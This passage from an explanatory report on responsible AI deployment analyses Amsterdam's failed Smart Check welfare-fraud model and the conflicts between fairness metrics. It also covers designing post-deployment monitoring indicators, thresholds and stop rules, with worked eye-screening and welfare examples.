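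*AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about environmental research, calling AI an opportunity "the world cannot afford to miss". It acknowledges the risks of bias, unequal access and AI's own environmental footprint. However, its argument is general, and it does not estimate what would be lost through delay in any particular case. Google DeepMind, which develops AI, partly funded the report, and two of the contributors work there.

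A deployer deciding whether to use a tool in a particular case first needs to know what people would get without it. If patients can already see a specialist within a week, the software has to do at least as well as the specialist. If they would otherwise see nobody, software that finds 70% of sick people could be well worth having, provided someone treats the people it finds.

The deployer also needs to know whether a less harmful method would work nearly as well. The Cambridge researchers suggest that conservationists consider whether surveys could replace cameras. A reserve could use both methods in the same area, compare their estimates of tiger numbers, and ask women how each affects their use of the forest. If the estimates were close, the cameras would add little to justify the harm.

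Who bears the risk also matters. In Jalisco, most of the patients the software might fail could also benefit from it, so adding up the gains and losses is a reasonable start. At Corbett, the women bear the risk, while the benefit goes mainly to tigers and to people elsewhere who value them. Better tiger counts don't compensate a woman who no longer feels safe in the forest, so the women should have a say in whether and where the cameras go up.

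When a deployer is unsure whether a tool is safe, it can compare the harm from waiting with the harm from deploying a faulty tool. Suppose a sound screening tool would save the sight of 20 people every six months, while one with a hidden fault would cause 80 people to lose theirs, because they would believe a false all-clear and stop seeing a doctor. A six-month test would reveal the fault and protect those 80 people, but if the tool is sound, 20 people would lose their sight during the delay. The expected harms are equal when the chance of a fault is 20%, since 0.8 × 20 = 0.2 × 80, so the deployer should test first if the chance is higher.

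This assumes that someone would discover the fault within six months of launch. If nobody checked and the faulty tool stayed in use for five years, 800 people would lose their sight as a result, and a test would be worth the delay if the chance of a fault exceeded about 2.4%. A deployer that pays for monitoring can therefore justify launching earlier than one that does not.

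## What happened when Amsterdam followed the responsible-AI guidance?

Amsterdam set out to avoid the failures of earlier Dutch systems. In 2019 the city began building Smart Check, a model to choose which welfare applications staff should investigate. The city assessed the risks, took outside advice, tested the model for bias and corrected the bias it found. In a live pilot in 2023, the model was biased again, this time against different groups, and was no better than staff at finding applications worth investigating. The city then stopped using the model.

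Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the project together. The city gave them code, documents and several versions of the model, but data protection law barred it from sharing applicants' records. The reporters therefore wrote tests that city staff ran on the real data, and the staff sent back totals for each group. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* acknowledges that this method required some trust and that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The totals largely agree with the city's internal reports.

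### What the city wanted to improve

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant and in some cases visit their home unannounced. An investigation may also delay payments. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures that city welfare policy adviser Harry Bodaar gave for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

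Amsterdam wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first selection. The city aimed to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of cases and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. It estimated that the model could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

### The model and its labels

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that calculates a separate contribution for each input and adds them up, so staff could see how much an applicant's assets, for example, raised the score. The model had 15 inputs, including earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

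The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. The city's guide for developers, *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), warns that this is often not enough, because seemingly harmless inputs can still be linked to a person's background. An explainable model can show that having had several addresses raised someone's score, but not whether staff had been too suspicious of people who move often.

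That question mattered because the model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. It was trained to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab, who heads a University of Amsterdam laboratory that the city consulted, warned that such data carry past biases into the model. If staff had wrongly labelled applicants from one ethnic group more often, the model could learn to do the same.

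The training cases also differed from ordinary applications. More than half were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If exactly half of the training cases deserved investigation, a score of 0.56 would mean odds of 56 to 44, or 1.27 times the starting odds of 1 to 1. If only 7% of new applications deserve investigation, their starting odds are 7 to 93, and multiplying those by 1.27 gives only about a 9% chance that an application with the same score deserves it. A threshold that looks sensible in training can therefore flag far too many people in use.

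### Who approved and who objected

*Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on Smart Check in the Algorithm Register, lists a data protection impact assessment, a human rights and algorithms impact assessment, an AI impact assessment and a quick security scan. It also describes three human checks, in which one employee would decide whether a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate, and a third would make the final decision. Staff would receive training and instructions not to trust the model too much.

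The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and other representatives, did not approve it. City staff first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. In response to its comments, they used fewer variables and dropped age, but after six months the council stopped taking part. In March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It added that only around 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm was "disproportionate".

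The city went ahead with the project. Its elected council learned of it only in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the live pilot.

### Four ways to measure fairness

Group fairness means a model does not treat people worse because of the group they belong to, such as women or foreign nationals. A team tests for it by calculating the same statistic for each group and comparing the results. The table shows four such statistics for the first version of Smart Check, calculated from the totals that Lighthouse Reports obtained.

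| Measure | What it counts | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Flagged people, as a share of the whole group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Precision | Correctly flagged people, as a share of those flagged | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| False-positive rate | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False-positive share | Wrongly flagged people, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |

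The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on three of the measures, but Dutch applicants on precision, because flagged Dutch applicants were more likely than flagged non-Dutch applicants to have done nothing wrong.

Amsterdam chose the last measure, the false-positive share. Officials wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups, and thought precision measured efficiency more than harm to vulnerable people. The false-positive share is also practical because a team can calculate it without knowing how many cases the model missed.

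But wrongly flagging the same share of each group can still be unfair to innocent people. The figures in the table imply that 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones counted as investigation-worthy. If the model had wrongly flagged 14% of all applicants in each group, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would have had a 35% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for an innocent Dutch applicant.

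The 60% and 47% could reflect bias. Every measure except the selection rate depends on someone's judgement of which applications deserved investigation. If that person is too harsh on one group, some of the model's wrong flags against the group will count as correct. The handbook tells developers to consider whether they trust these judgements before choosing a measure based on errors. If they don't, it suggests asking whether the model's result would change if the same applicant belonged to a different group.

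### Why the measures conflict

The measures conflict when groups have different base rates, meaning that what the model is meant to detect is more common in one group than in another. Suppose 1,000 people in each of two groups apply for welfare, and 200 applications in group A and 100 in group B contain serious errors. The city keeps one threshold for group A and tries three for group B, each of which makes the groups equal on a different measure.

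| | Group A | B, equal false-positive rate | B, equal precision | B, equal selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 120 | 60 | 45 | 66 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 | 30 | 134 |
| Selection rate | 20% | 15% | 7.5% | 20% |
| Precision | 60% | 40% | 60% | 33% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 3% | 15% |

No threshold makes the groups equal on all three measures. If the city flagged the same number of people in both groups and the same share of those flags was correct, it would wrongly flag the same number in each. But group A has 800 innocent applicants and group B has 900, so the false-positive rates would differ.

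Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proved a related result about precision and the two kinds of error. If p is a group's base rate, then:

false-positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × sensitivity

The formula starts from the correct flags, which make up p × sensitivity of the group. Multiplying by (1 − precision) ÷ precision gives the share of the group wrongly flagged, and dividing that share by the innocent share, 1 − p, gives the false-positive rate. If both groups in the example had the same precision and sensitivity, innocent people in group A would be 2.25 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in group B, because p ÷ (1 − p) is 0.25 for group A and 0.11 for group B.

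*Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) cites a theorem by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan showing that the conflict disappears only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. In other cases, *Fairness Metrics* (2020) notes that a team can still equalize both precision and sensitivity across groups if it accepts a gap in false-positive rates.

A team therefore has to decide which inequality does the most harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false-negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false-positive rates for a decision to detain someone. Amsterdam's handbook makes a similar distinction between helping people and punishing them. For someone who has done nothing wrong, a welfare investigation is closer to punishment than to help, so the city had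 good reason to focus on false positives, even if the measure it used was debatable.

### The first bias and the attempt to remove it

In May 2022 the city ran the first version of the model on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. On the city's chosen measure, it was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

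The city also measured its caseworkers' bias in the same way, which organisations rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the developers reweighted its training data, which means that they made some past cases count for more than others. In an invented example, staff labelled 60 of 100 non-Western applicants and 40 of 100 Western applicants investigation-worthy. The developers give each case one of two weights:

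| | Labelled investigation-worthy | Not labelled investigation-worthy |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Western | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 |
| Western | 40 cases × 1.25 = 50 | 60 cases × 0.83 = 50 |

In the weighted data, half of each group is investigation-worthy, so inputs that merely reveal nationality are less useful for the model's predictions. The developers do not have to change any labels or give the model anyone's nationality.

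On the test data, this largely worked. The false-positive shares of Western and non-Western applicants became almost equal, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in precision between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially. The first version had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and the gap between these groups also widened. The city did not notice the growing gap for parents because its bias analysis did not look at whether applicants had children.

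Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, warned about combinations of groups. Suppose a model wrongly flags 6% of migrant men, 14% of migrant women, 14% of other men and 6% of other women, with equal numbers of applicants in each group. The rate is then 10% for men, women, migrants and non-migrants, so the model looks fair when sex and migration background are checked separately, even though it wrongly flags migrant women more than twice as often as migrant men. A team can test for such combinations, but each contains fewer people than the groups it combines, and de Zwart argued that there would always be a finer combination left to check.

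### The live pilot

The city then used the model to select real applications in a pilot. The register lists April to July 2023 as the pilot period and September 2023 as the end date, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The register's dates may be the original plan, since its text describes the pilot in the present tense and the decision as still to come.

The model scored nearly 1,600 applications. Officials mainly wanted to know whether it treated applicants without bias and whether it selected better and more fairly than caseworkers. Accounts differ on how the city compared the model with caseworkers. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, a person reviewed the same applications at the same time. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old selection, so the city could no longer compare the two directly. The register supports the second account, since it describes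 employees who checked the model's flags but not a separate group who made their own selection. If that account is right, the city was comparing the model with caseworkers' earlier performance on other applications.

The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and an investigation was hardly any more likely than before to find a real problem.

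The low threshold probably explains the extra investigations. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could easily have fixed this by raising the threshold, but found the reversed bias harder to explain. The reweighting may have overcorrected, or the applicants may have differed from those in the test data. Chance could also have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, it would have wrongly flagged about 22% more women than men. A model that treated both sexes alike would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

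The city ended the pilot without proof that the model discriminated. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating. He and others wanted perhaps another 12 months of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later said it would have been very hard to justify a model with "enormous bias". Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the final decision to shelve the project to autumn 2024. The city estimates it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

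### A fairer selection or the wrong idea?

Some of the people who built Smart Check considered it progress even though it failed. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on it, pointed out that the decision to stop returned the city to caseworkers whose own selections were also biased. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically.

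The city's later record gives some support to this argument. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie*, an unfinished letter to the city council from about 2024, lists safeguards for human decisions, such as a second employee who checks each one and a training course on prejudice. It does not give error rates by group for these decisions, though the city had calculated such rates for the model. The letter reports 301 complaints between 2021 and 2023 about how staff treated people, but these are a poor substitute for error rates because the city does not sort them by type.

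The Participation Council objected to the model regardless of its results. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, readily agreed that the existing process discriminated, and added that the council had always said so. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the constant demands for documents and its own distrust of people on welfare. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied.

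A better model would not have resolved the council's objections. If a city wrongly investigates equal shares of men and women, it is still investigating innocent people, and the council thought that 3% fraud did not justify scoring everyone who applied. But rejecting the model did not end the investigations, so the council's case is strongest as an argument for fewer and gentler investigations, however people are selected. The draft letter moves partway towards this, with plans to lower fines and stop treating people who make small mistakes as fraudsters.

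Choosing applications at random would avoid bias in the selection, since every applicant would have the same chance of being investigated. But if 7% of applications deserved an investigation, 93 of every 100 investigations would find nothing. That might be acceptable for a brief check of documents, but not for a home visit.

### Why the pilot caught what the assessments missed

The impact assessments and outside reviews could identify bias as a risk, but they could not show how the corrected model would treat new applicants. Finding that out required running the model on real applications and checking who was wrongly flagged. The city had chosen its fairness measure and the pilot's two main questions beforehand, so officials could not easily switch to a more flattering measure afterwards. It also had caseworkers who could go back to selecting applications themselves. The guidance did not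 prevent the bias, but a limited pilot exposed it within months, whereas the Dutch childcare benefits model ran for more than six years.

The pilot could have been safer and more informative. Caseworkers could have continued to select applications as usual while the model scored the same ones without showing them the results. Experts could then have examined a sample of the applications that only the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants, as they had in 2022. This would have given the city its direct comparison without putting any applicant under investigation because of an unproven model.

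Other governments may also find it hard to learn from the result. The city's register entry, last updated in September 2025, marks Smart Check as out of use. But it still says the model selects applications better than staff do and treats almost all groups more equally, and it does not mention that the pilot found otherwise.

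## What should be measured after deployment?

Amsterdam's officials could tell that their welfare model had failed because they had decided before the pilot what to count. Many deployers start with only principles, such as fairness or safety, which don't specify what to measure. *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of responsible AI in British public services, notes that policies in this field cover more than 30 principles, with little consistency between documents. It finds too little agreement on how to measure these principles continuously in live services, and too few practical tools for doing so.

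### From a principle to an indicator

In an article for IDR, an Indian publication on development, Avani Kapur and Sidharth Santhosh discuss software that plans routes for a city's rubbish trucks. They would judge it by whether collection becomes more regular and the differences between wards narrow, rather than by how many routes it generates. With invented numbers, a city could turn the principle of fairness into an indicator for this software in six steps:

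1. Name the harm and who bears it. Rubbish piles up in some neighbourhoods because the software plans routes that the trucks cannot finish. The residents bear this harm, and most of them will never see the software.
2. Choose a measurement. The city counts missed collections per 1,000 scheduled ones, separately for each ward.
3. Find the data. The trucks' location records show which streets they visited but not whether the crew emptied the bins, so the city also needs spot checks.
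4. Record a baseline before launch. Over three months on the old routes, crews miss 20 collections per 1,000 in the average ward and 35 in the worst.
5. Set a threshold. The city will act if any ward exceeds 40 for two weeks in a row.
6. Name an owner and an action. The head of collections sends an extra truck within a day, and returns the ward to its old routes if the problem lasts a month.

A team that starts with the third step tends to measure whatever its computers already record. Researchers call this the streetlight effect, after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight, rather than where he lost them, because he can see there. The baseline is the hardest step to make up later because the old service can't be measured once it has been replaced.

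The last two steps are easy to leave vague. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers questions that outside assessors can ask an organisation's leaders, including who monitors the system, what the existing baselines are and what would make them shut it down. A deployer that cannot answer the last question has no stop rule, which is a condition set in advance that requires it to pause or withdraw the system.

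Identifying who a system harms can change whether it is judged a success. The Indian state of Telangana linked more than 30 government databases to find people not entitled to food ration cards. According to a government presentation described by Kapur and Santhosh, a 2016 pilot in Hyderabad removed a net total of about 86,000 cards and saved 46 million rupees a month. Officials had first removed about 100,000 cards, but about 19,000 people reapplied, and officials restored the cards of about 14,000 of them, or about three in four.

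The savings figure counts everyone who did not reapply as correctly removed. People who knew they were entitled were probably more likely to reapply, so the share of the rest removed by mistake may be far below three in four. But if even a tenth of the other 81,000 cards belonged to entitled households, 8,100 households lost their food ration and are counted as savings. Kapur and Santhosh therefore want governments to report restored cards and successful appeals next to the savings.

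The restoration rate depends on whom it counts. In a later court-ordered review across the state, officials had approved 15,471 of 205,734 applications (7.5%) by July 2022. A team that doesn't say whom its rate covers could report either figure.

### Six kinds of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts monitoring into six categories meant to cover the whole field. The examples in the table come from the cases above, and the last column gives some of the difficulties that NIST recorded.

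| Category | Example of what to check | Difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether eye-screening software still finds as many sick patients as it did at launch | Few agreed baselines and thresholds; verified outcomes that arrive late or never |
| Operations | How long images take to upload from a rural clinic | Records scattered across many computers; costs other than computing |
| Human factors | Whether nurses understand what a rejected image means | Little research on how people and systems change each other; surveys that users ignore |
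| Security | Whether outsiders could obtain patients' images | Systems that behave differently when someone is monitoring them |
| Compliance | Whether a fraud model uses nationality unlawfully | Rules that keep changing and differ between places |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether fewer people in the region lose their sight | No settled measures of benefit; incident logs that miss harm spread over thousands of people |

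The categories came from a review of 87 papers and three online workshops in April and May 2025. The workshops had 33, 26 and 157 participants, a total of 216, although Rao and colleagues report more than 250. Two reviewers sorted excerpts from the papers and statements from the participants into categories. The categories are a useful list of what practitioners find difficult, but they do not show how many organisations monitor their systems or whether monitoring prevents harm. They are also most relevant to advanced generative AI, whereas many public-good systems are simpler prediction models.

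Many difficulties affect all six categories. Monitoring costs money and needs skilled staff, there are few trusted standards, and organisations have little incentive to share incident reports. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." Another did not know what the plan was once a monitor had detected something unusual, which suggests that monitoring often lacks an owner and a planned action.

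Monitoring can also intrude on the people it should protect. A clinic that wants to find out whether software misses more disease among speakers of one language has to record each patient's language, and somebody could misuse that record. The clinic can limit the risk by keeping the language data apart from patients' names and giving the monitoring team only the totals.

Human factors produced more distinct gaps than any other category. They also took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published papers, and Rao and colleagues think the subject may be underexplored. In the Thai eye clinics, for example, a software log would have recorded every rejected image, but only somebody who watched or asked the nurses could have learned that some took a rejection to mean the eye was healthy.

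The large-scale category leaves out general social indicators, because NIST restricted its report to the AI system and the parts that interact with it directly. A region's rate of sight loss is a borderline case, even though the purpose of an eye-screening programme is to lower it.

### Two teams' own lists

Two sets of indicators from GPAI's 2023 mentoring round show how hard it is to choose what to measure. Wysdom listed 13 indicators for chatbots. The ergoCub team, whose wearable devices are meant to prevent injuries at work, listed measures such as the rates of data breaches and consent, and how often users depart from the system's advice. Measures like these are better than a general promise because a bad result can embarrass the team that chose them. But several of these measures could show good results even when people are being harmed.

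An absence of lawsuits is weak evidence that a system is doing no harm. To sue, people have to know that they were harmed, connect the harm to the system and be able to pay a lawyer. Suppose a chatbot's wrong advice harms 500 tenants and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of suing. The chance that nobody sues is about 61% (0.999^500). If New York landlords turned tenants away on the MyCity chatbot's advice, those tenants would not have known that it was involved. For a public chatbot, Kapur and Santhosh suggest measures closer to the user's experience, such as the accuracy of its answers, the questions it fails to answer, its performance in each language and how often it successfully transfers people to a human official.

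The rate of data breaches has a similar fault, since an organisation that never looks for breaches will report none.

A consent rate means little when the employer asks for consent. If 98% of warehouse workers agree to wear a sensor, they might like it or fear what happens to people who refuse. An independent party could ask instead, without telling managers who declined, and check a year later whether those workers received fewer shifts. Even free consent would not address the workers' fear that managers would use the records against them. Counting how often managers open an individual worker's record would address it, provided that managers cannot edit the log.

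The override rate, which is the share of the system's advice that users reject, can be high or low whether or not users are catching the bad advice. Suppose supervisors in two hypothetical warehouses accept all the good advice they get. In the first, 2% of the advice is bad and supervisors reject all of it. In the second, 20% is bad and they reject only a tenth of it. Both warehouses have an override rate of 2%. To tell them apart, the team has to establish which advice was bad, for instance by having an ergonomist review a random sample, and then report the shares of bad and good advice that supervisors rejected.

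### Spain's list and a German audit

AESIA (2025), Spain's agency for supervising AI, has published a non-binding guideline on monitoring high-risk systems after they reach the market. It usefully defines an indicator as a piece of data combined with a scale and an impact. For an insulin pump, the data might be a blood sugar reading of 115 milligrams per decilitre. The scale is the acceptable range, 70 to 99 in the guideline's example, and the impact is what a higher reading implies, in this case that somebody should examine the patient's condition.

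An annex to the guideline lists 27 indicators in four tables, which cover the AI system, its infrastructure, its users' actions and its security. Most are things a computer can log automatically, such as processor load, logins and temperature. Only four concern whether the predictions are right. None compares groups of people, counts complaints or measures energy or water use. AESIA presents the annex largely as a minimum to expand after a risk assessment, but a busy team may well stop there.

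Two of the annex's example thresholds also contradict each other. One allows an error rate of up to 10%, and the other sets a desired minimum accuracy of 85%. Accuracy is 100% minus the error rate, so a system that is wrong 12% of the time would fail the first threshold and meet the second.

In the guideline's main example, a company uses AI to help decide whom to promote. An alert goes off because the ethnic mix of the employees in the data has changed, and when the team investigates, it discovers that the system has been disadvantaging some groups all along. The team found this by luck, because the alert would never have gone off if the mix had stayed steady. Comparing promotion rates and errors between groups from launch would be a more dependable check.

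The guideline is stronger on missing ground truth. Nobody can know whether an employee the system passed over would have done well in a senior job. AESIA recommends that managers assess a control sample of employees in the old way, so the company can compare their decisions with the system's. This is practical, but it treats the managers' judgement as the standard, and Amsterdam found that its caseworkers were biased too.

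*Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) describes a German method for auditing AI projects that claim to serve the public interest or sustainability. The Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society developed it with Greenpeace and Economy for the Common Good, an organisation that audits companies. Outside researchers interview the project's organisational lead and its technical lead at least twice each, covering 68 topics and 218 questions in total. They ask whether the team considered solutions without AI, whether it noticed unintended outcomes and how people can complain.

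The auditors then rate the project on 32 criteria, using a five-step scale from green to red. The criteria fall into six clusters: governance; transparency and participation; facts about the model and data; and social, environmental and economic sustainability. A matrix arranges the criteria by the stage of the system's life at which each matters most. One criterion is whether there is convincing evidence that the project has achieved its intended outcomes, which auditors cannot determine from a log of processor load.

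But the auditors learn about the project mainly from the people who run it. They interview users or affected people only "if necessary and relevant for the specific case". Many of the criteria are also about whether the team has sufficiently considered a problem, so a thoughtful team with a harmful system could earn too high a rating. Züger and colleagues had completed two audits when they submitted the paper and planned 15 in total. The project page, HIIG's *Impact AI*, mentions around three case studies a year. Auditors working on this scale can question a project's purpose, but they can't catch day-to-day faults such as a broken camera. Deployers need frequent measurements to catch those faults, and an occasional outside review to check whether they are measuring the right things.

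### Energy and water

Environmental cost belongs among the indicators for any system that claims to do good, since the people who bear it are often not the people who benefit. The basic sums are short:

- electricity (kilowatt-hours) = average power (kilowatts) × hours of use
- cooling water (litres) = electricity × litres per kilowatt-hour at that data centre
- emissions (kilograms of carbon dioxide) = electricity × kilograms per kilowatt-hour on that grid

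Suppose an eye-screening programme runs its software on a server that draws 0.3 kilowatts for 40 hours a week, using 12 kilowatt-hours. At 2 litres of water and 0.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, that comes to 24 litres and 6 kilograms a week. Züger and colleagues name free tools that help with such estimates, including CodeCarbon and Carbon Tracker. A deployer that rents a language model usually cannot measure what the supplier's computers use and emit, so it has to ask for the figures in its contract.

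Computing may produce the smaller part of an AI system's emissions. Rao and colleagues list indirect effects beyond computing as a gap in current monitoring. If 65 healthy people a week each drive 60 kilometres to a hospital because the software flagged them or could not read their images, they drive 3,900 kilometres in total. At 0.15 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilometre, their cars emit 585 kilograms, nearly 100 times as much as the server. Better photographs would then reduce emissions more than a more efficient model would. Computing would matter more for a chatbot that answers millions of questions and doesn't cause anyone to travel.

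A programme should report its total energy and water consumption as well as the amount per use. If the energy for each screening halves while the number of screenings triples, total energy consumption rises by 50%. The programme should also report where it uses water, because using a litre affects residents more in a dry district than where rain is plentiful.

The programme should also record the environmental benefits. If all the patients would otherwise have travelled to a specialist, the programme prevents far more driving than it causes. Züger and colleagues argue that AI's environmental harms and benefits can hardly be weighed against each other on a global scale, and that people have to analyse them case by case. Even within one case, saving petrol in one district doesn't replace well water used in another, so the programme should list the harms and benefits separately.

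### An eye-screening programme, week by week

The invented programme sees 1,000 people a week, of whom 100 have the disease and 50 speak a minority language. In its pilot, the software could not grade the images of 10% of patients. On the rest, it had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. The programme refers everyone whose images the software flags or cannot grade, and half of those referred see a specialist within four weeks.

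| Indicator | Who bears the harm | Measurement and data | Baseline | Threshold | Owner and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungradable images | Patients who need another examination | Share of patients the software cannot grade, by clinic (software log) | 10% | 15% at any clinic | Clinic manager checks camera and lighting the next day |
| False reassurance | Patients who take a rejected image for a healthy eye | Share of ungradable patients who leave without a referral (log matched with referrals) | 3% | 6% | Head nurse retrains staff and rewrites the message on the screen |
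| Missed disease | Sick people who receive an all-clear | Missed cases per 1,000 all-clears (specialists read the images of a random 50 a week) | 12 | 20 over a quarter | Medical director stops automatic all-clears until specialists find the cause |
| Missed disease, minority language | Sick speakers of that language | The same, but for all of their all-clears (about 40 a week) | Unknown, as the pilot was too small | 20 over a quarter | Medical director has specialists read all of this group's images |
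| False alarms | Healthy people who face worry and a journey | Share of flagged patients found healthy on examination (hospital records) | 33% | 45% over a month | Technical lead checks whether patients, cameras or software changed |
| Follow-up | Patients with disease that nobody treats | Share of all referred patients who see a specialist within four weeks (hospital records) | 50% | 45% over a month | Referral coordinator phones patients; programme invites fewer new ones |
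| Serious reports | Patients and their families | Reports of sight loss after an all-clear (complaints line, hospital staff) | 0 | 1 | Medical director investigates within two days |
| Environmental cost | Local residents and people whom climate change affects | Weekly electricity, cooling water and driving by healthy people referred | 12 kWh, 24 litres, 3,900 km | Any of these 50% higher | Operations manager finds the cause |

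The pilot provides several baselines. Each week the software grades 900 people, 90 of them sick. It flags 81 of the sick and about 40 of the 810 healthy people, so a third of its flags are wrong. About 780 people receive an all-clear, and nine of them are sick, which is 12 per 1,000. If that figure rose to 20, the software's sensitivity would have fallen to about 83%. The hospital examines only people the programme refers, so the all-clears need a separate check. That check covers too few patients to judge a single week, so its threshold applies to quarterly results.

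The denominator matters here, as it did in Telangana. The follow-up indicator includes everyone the programme refers, so a patient nobody phoned counts as a failure. If the programme counted only patients with an appointment, it could improve the figure by booking fewer patients.

The checks take specialists only about three hours a week, to read about 90 extra sets of images at two minutes each. The programme has to set aside those hours before launch, because staff will drop the checks first when the clinic is busy.

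### Why not combine everything into one score?

A minister or funder may ask for a single figure. If the programme averages five percentages to produce one, the average could stay the same after an update that makes the software faster but worse at reading the images of minority-language patients.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| People screened, as a share of the target | 80 | 95 |
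| Results delivered within ten minutes | 80 | 95 |
| Time the software is online | 90 | 90 |
| Sensitivity, majority-language patients | 90 | 90 |
| Sensitivity, minority-language patients | 90 | 60 |
| Average | 86 | 86 |

The average stays the same, although the software will miss about 70 more sick people a year. Different weights would not solve the problem, because any set of weights implies that some gain in speed makes up for missed disease. Few officials would defend that trade-off if they had to state it. Each RAI KPI should therefore have its own threshold and appear on the same page as the performance figures, where the same people will see it. Züger and colleagues do something similar when they display their criteria in a matrix.

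A single score is useful because managers have little time and may not read a page with 27 numbers. A programme can instead keep the list short and put any measure that has crossed its threshold at the top. Averaging is reasonable when the numbers measure the same thing, such as one clinic's ungradable images on different days.

Indicators need testing as well. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI*, point out that people often use metrics to measure progress in responsible AI, but that less work has examined whether those metrics are robust and reliable. The paper's guidelines for reliable metrics draw on research on fairness metrics for recommender systems, the software that suggests films or products. A team can run a simple test of its own indicator by feeding it invented records with a known fault, such as the software missing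 a disease twice as often in one group as in others, and checking whether the figure changes.

A measure that tracked something well tends to stop doing so when people use it as a target. Participants in NIST's workshops named this problem, known as Goodhart's law, as a major challenge. In the eye-screening programme, a clinic manager under pressure to keep ungradable images below 15% could clean the camera, loosen the software's quality check so that it grades blurred images, or turn away patients with cataracts, whose eyes are harder to photograph. All three would lower the percentage, but the last two would leave more disease undetected.

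Pairing indicators makes them harder to game. If a clinic grades blurred images, missed disease should rise as ungradable images fall. If it turns patients away, fewer people will be photographed than arrived, so reception should count arrivals. The specialists who check the all-clear results should work for someone other than the clinic manager.

An unexplained improvement deserves as much attention as a decline. AESIA advises special care when a system's figures improve although nobody has changed the system, because people may have begun to choose inputs that suit it. Retraining can have a similar effect. If a company retrains its promotion software on the software's own recommended promotions, new recommendations will increasingly match earlier ones. AESIA's guideline recommends retraining the software on a control sample of employees whom human experts promoted.

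## How can a monitoring team tell real deterioration from chance?

Every indicator varies from week to week, even when nothing has changed. Suppose the eye-screening programme moves to a region with less disease, where only 20 of its 1,000 weekly patients (2%) are sick. If the software finds 90% of sick people in the long run, it will still miss four or more of the 20 in about 13% of weeks, making sensitivity appear to fall to 80% or below. The team will waste much of its time if it investigates every such week, but may overlook a broken camera if it ignores them all. Statistical methods let the team choose how often to make each mistake, though they can't remove the trade-off.

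### Why an average can hide a failing subgroup

As in the earlier pilot example, good results for most patients can hide poor ones for a small group. In the new region, 10% of patients speak a minority language, including about two of the 20 sick people each week. If sensitivity fell to 60% for this subgroup alone, overall sensitivity would fall only to 87%, which would be hard to notice because the weekly figure typically moves by about seven points by chance. But over a year, the software would miss about 42 of the subgroup's 104 sick people instead of 10.

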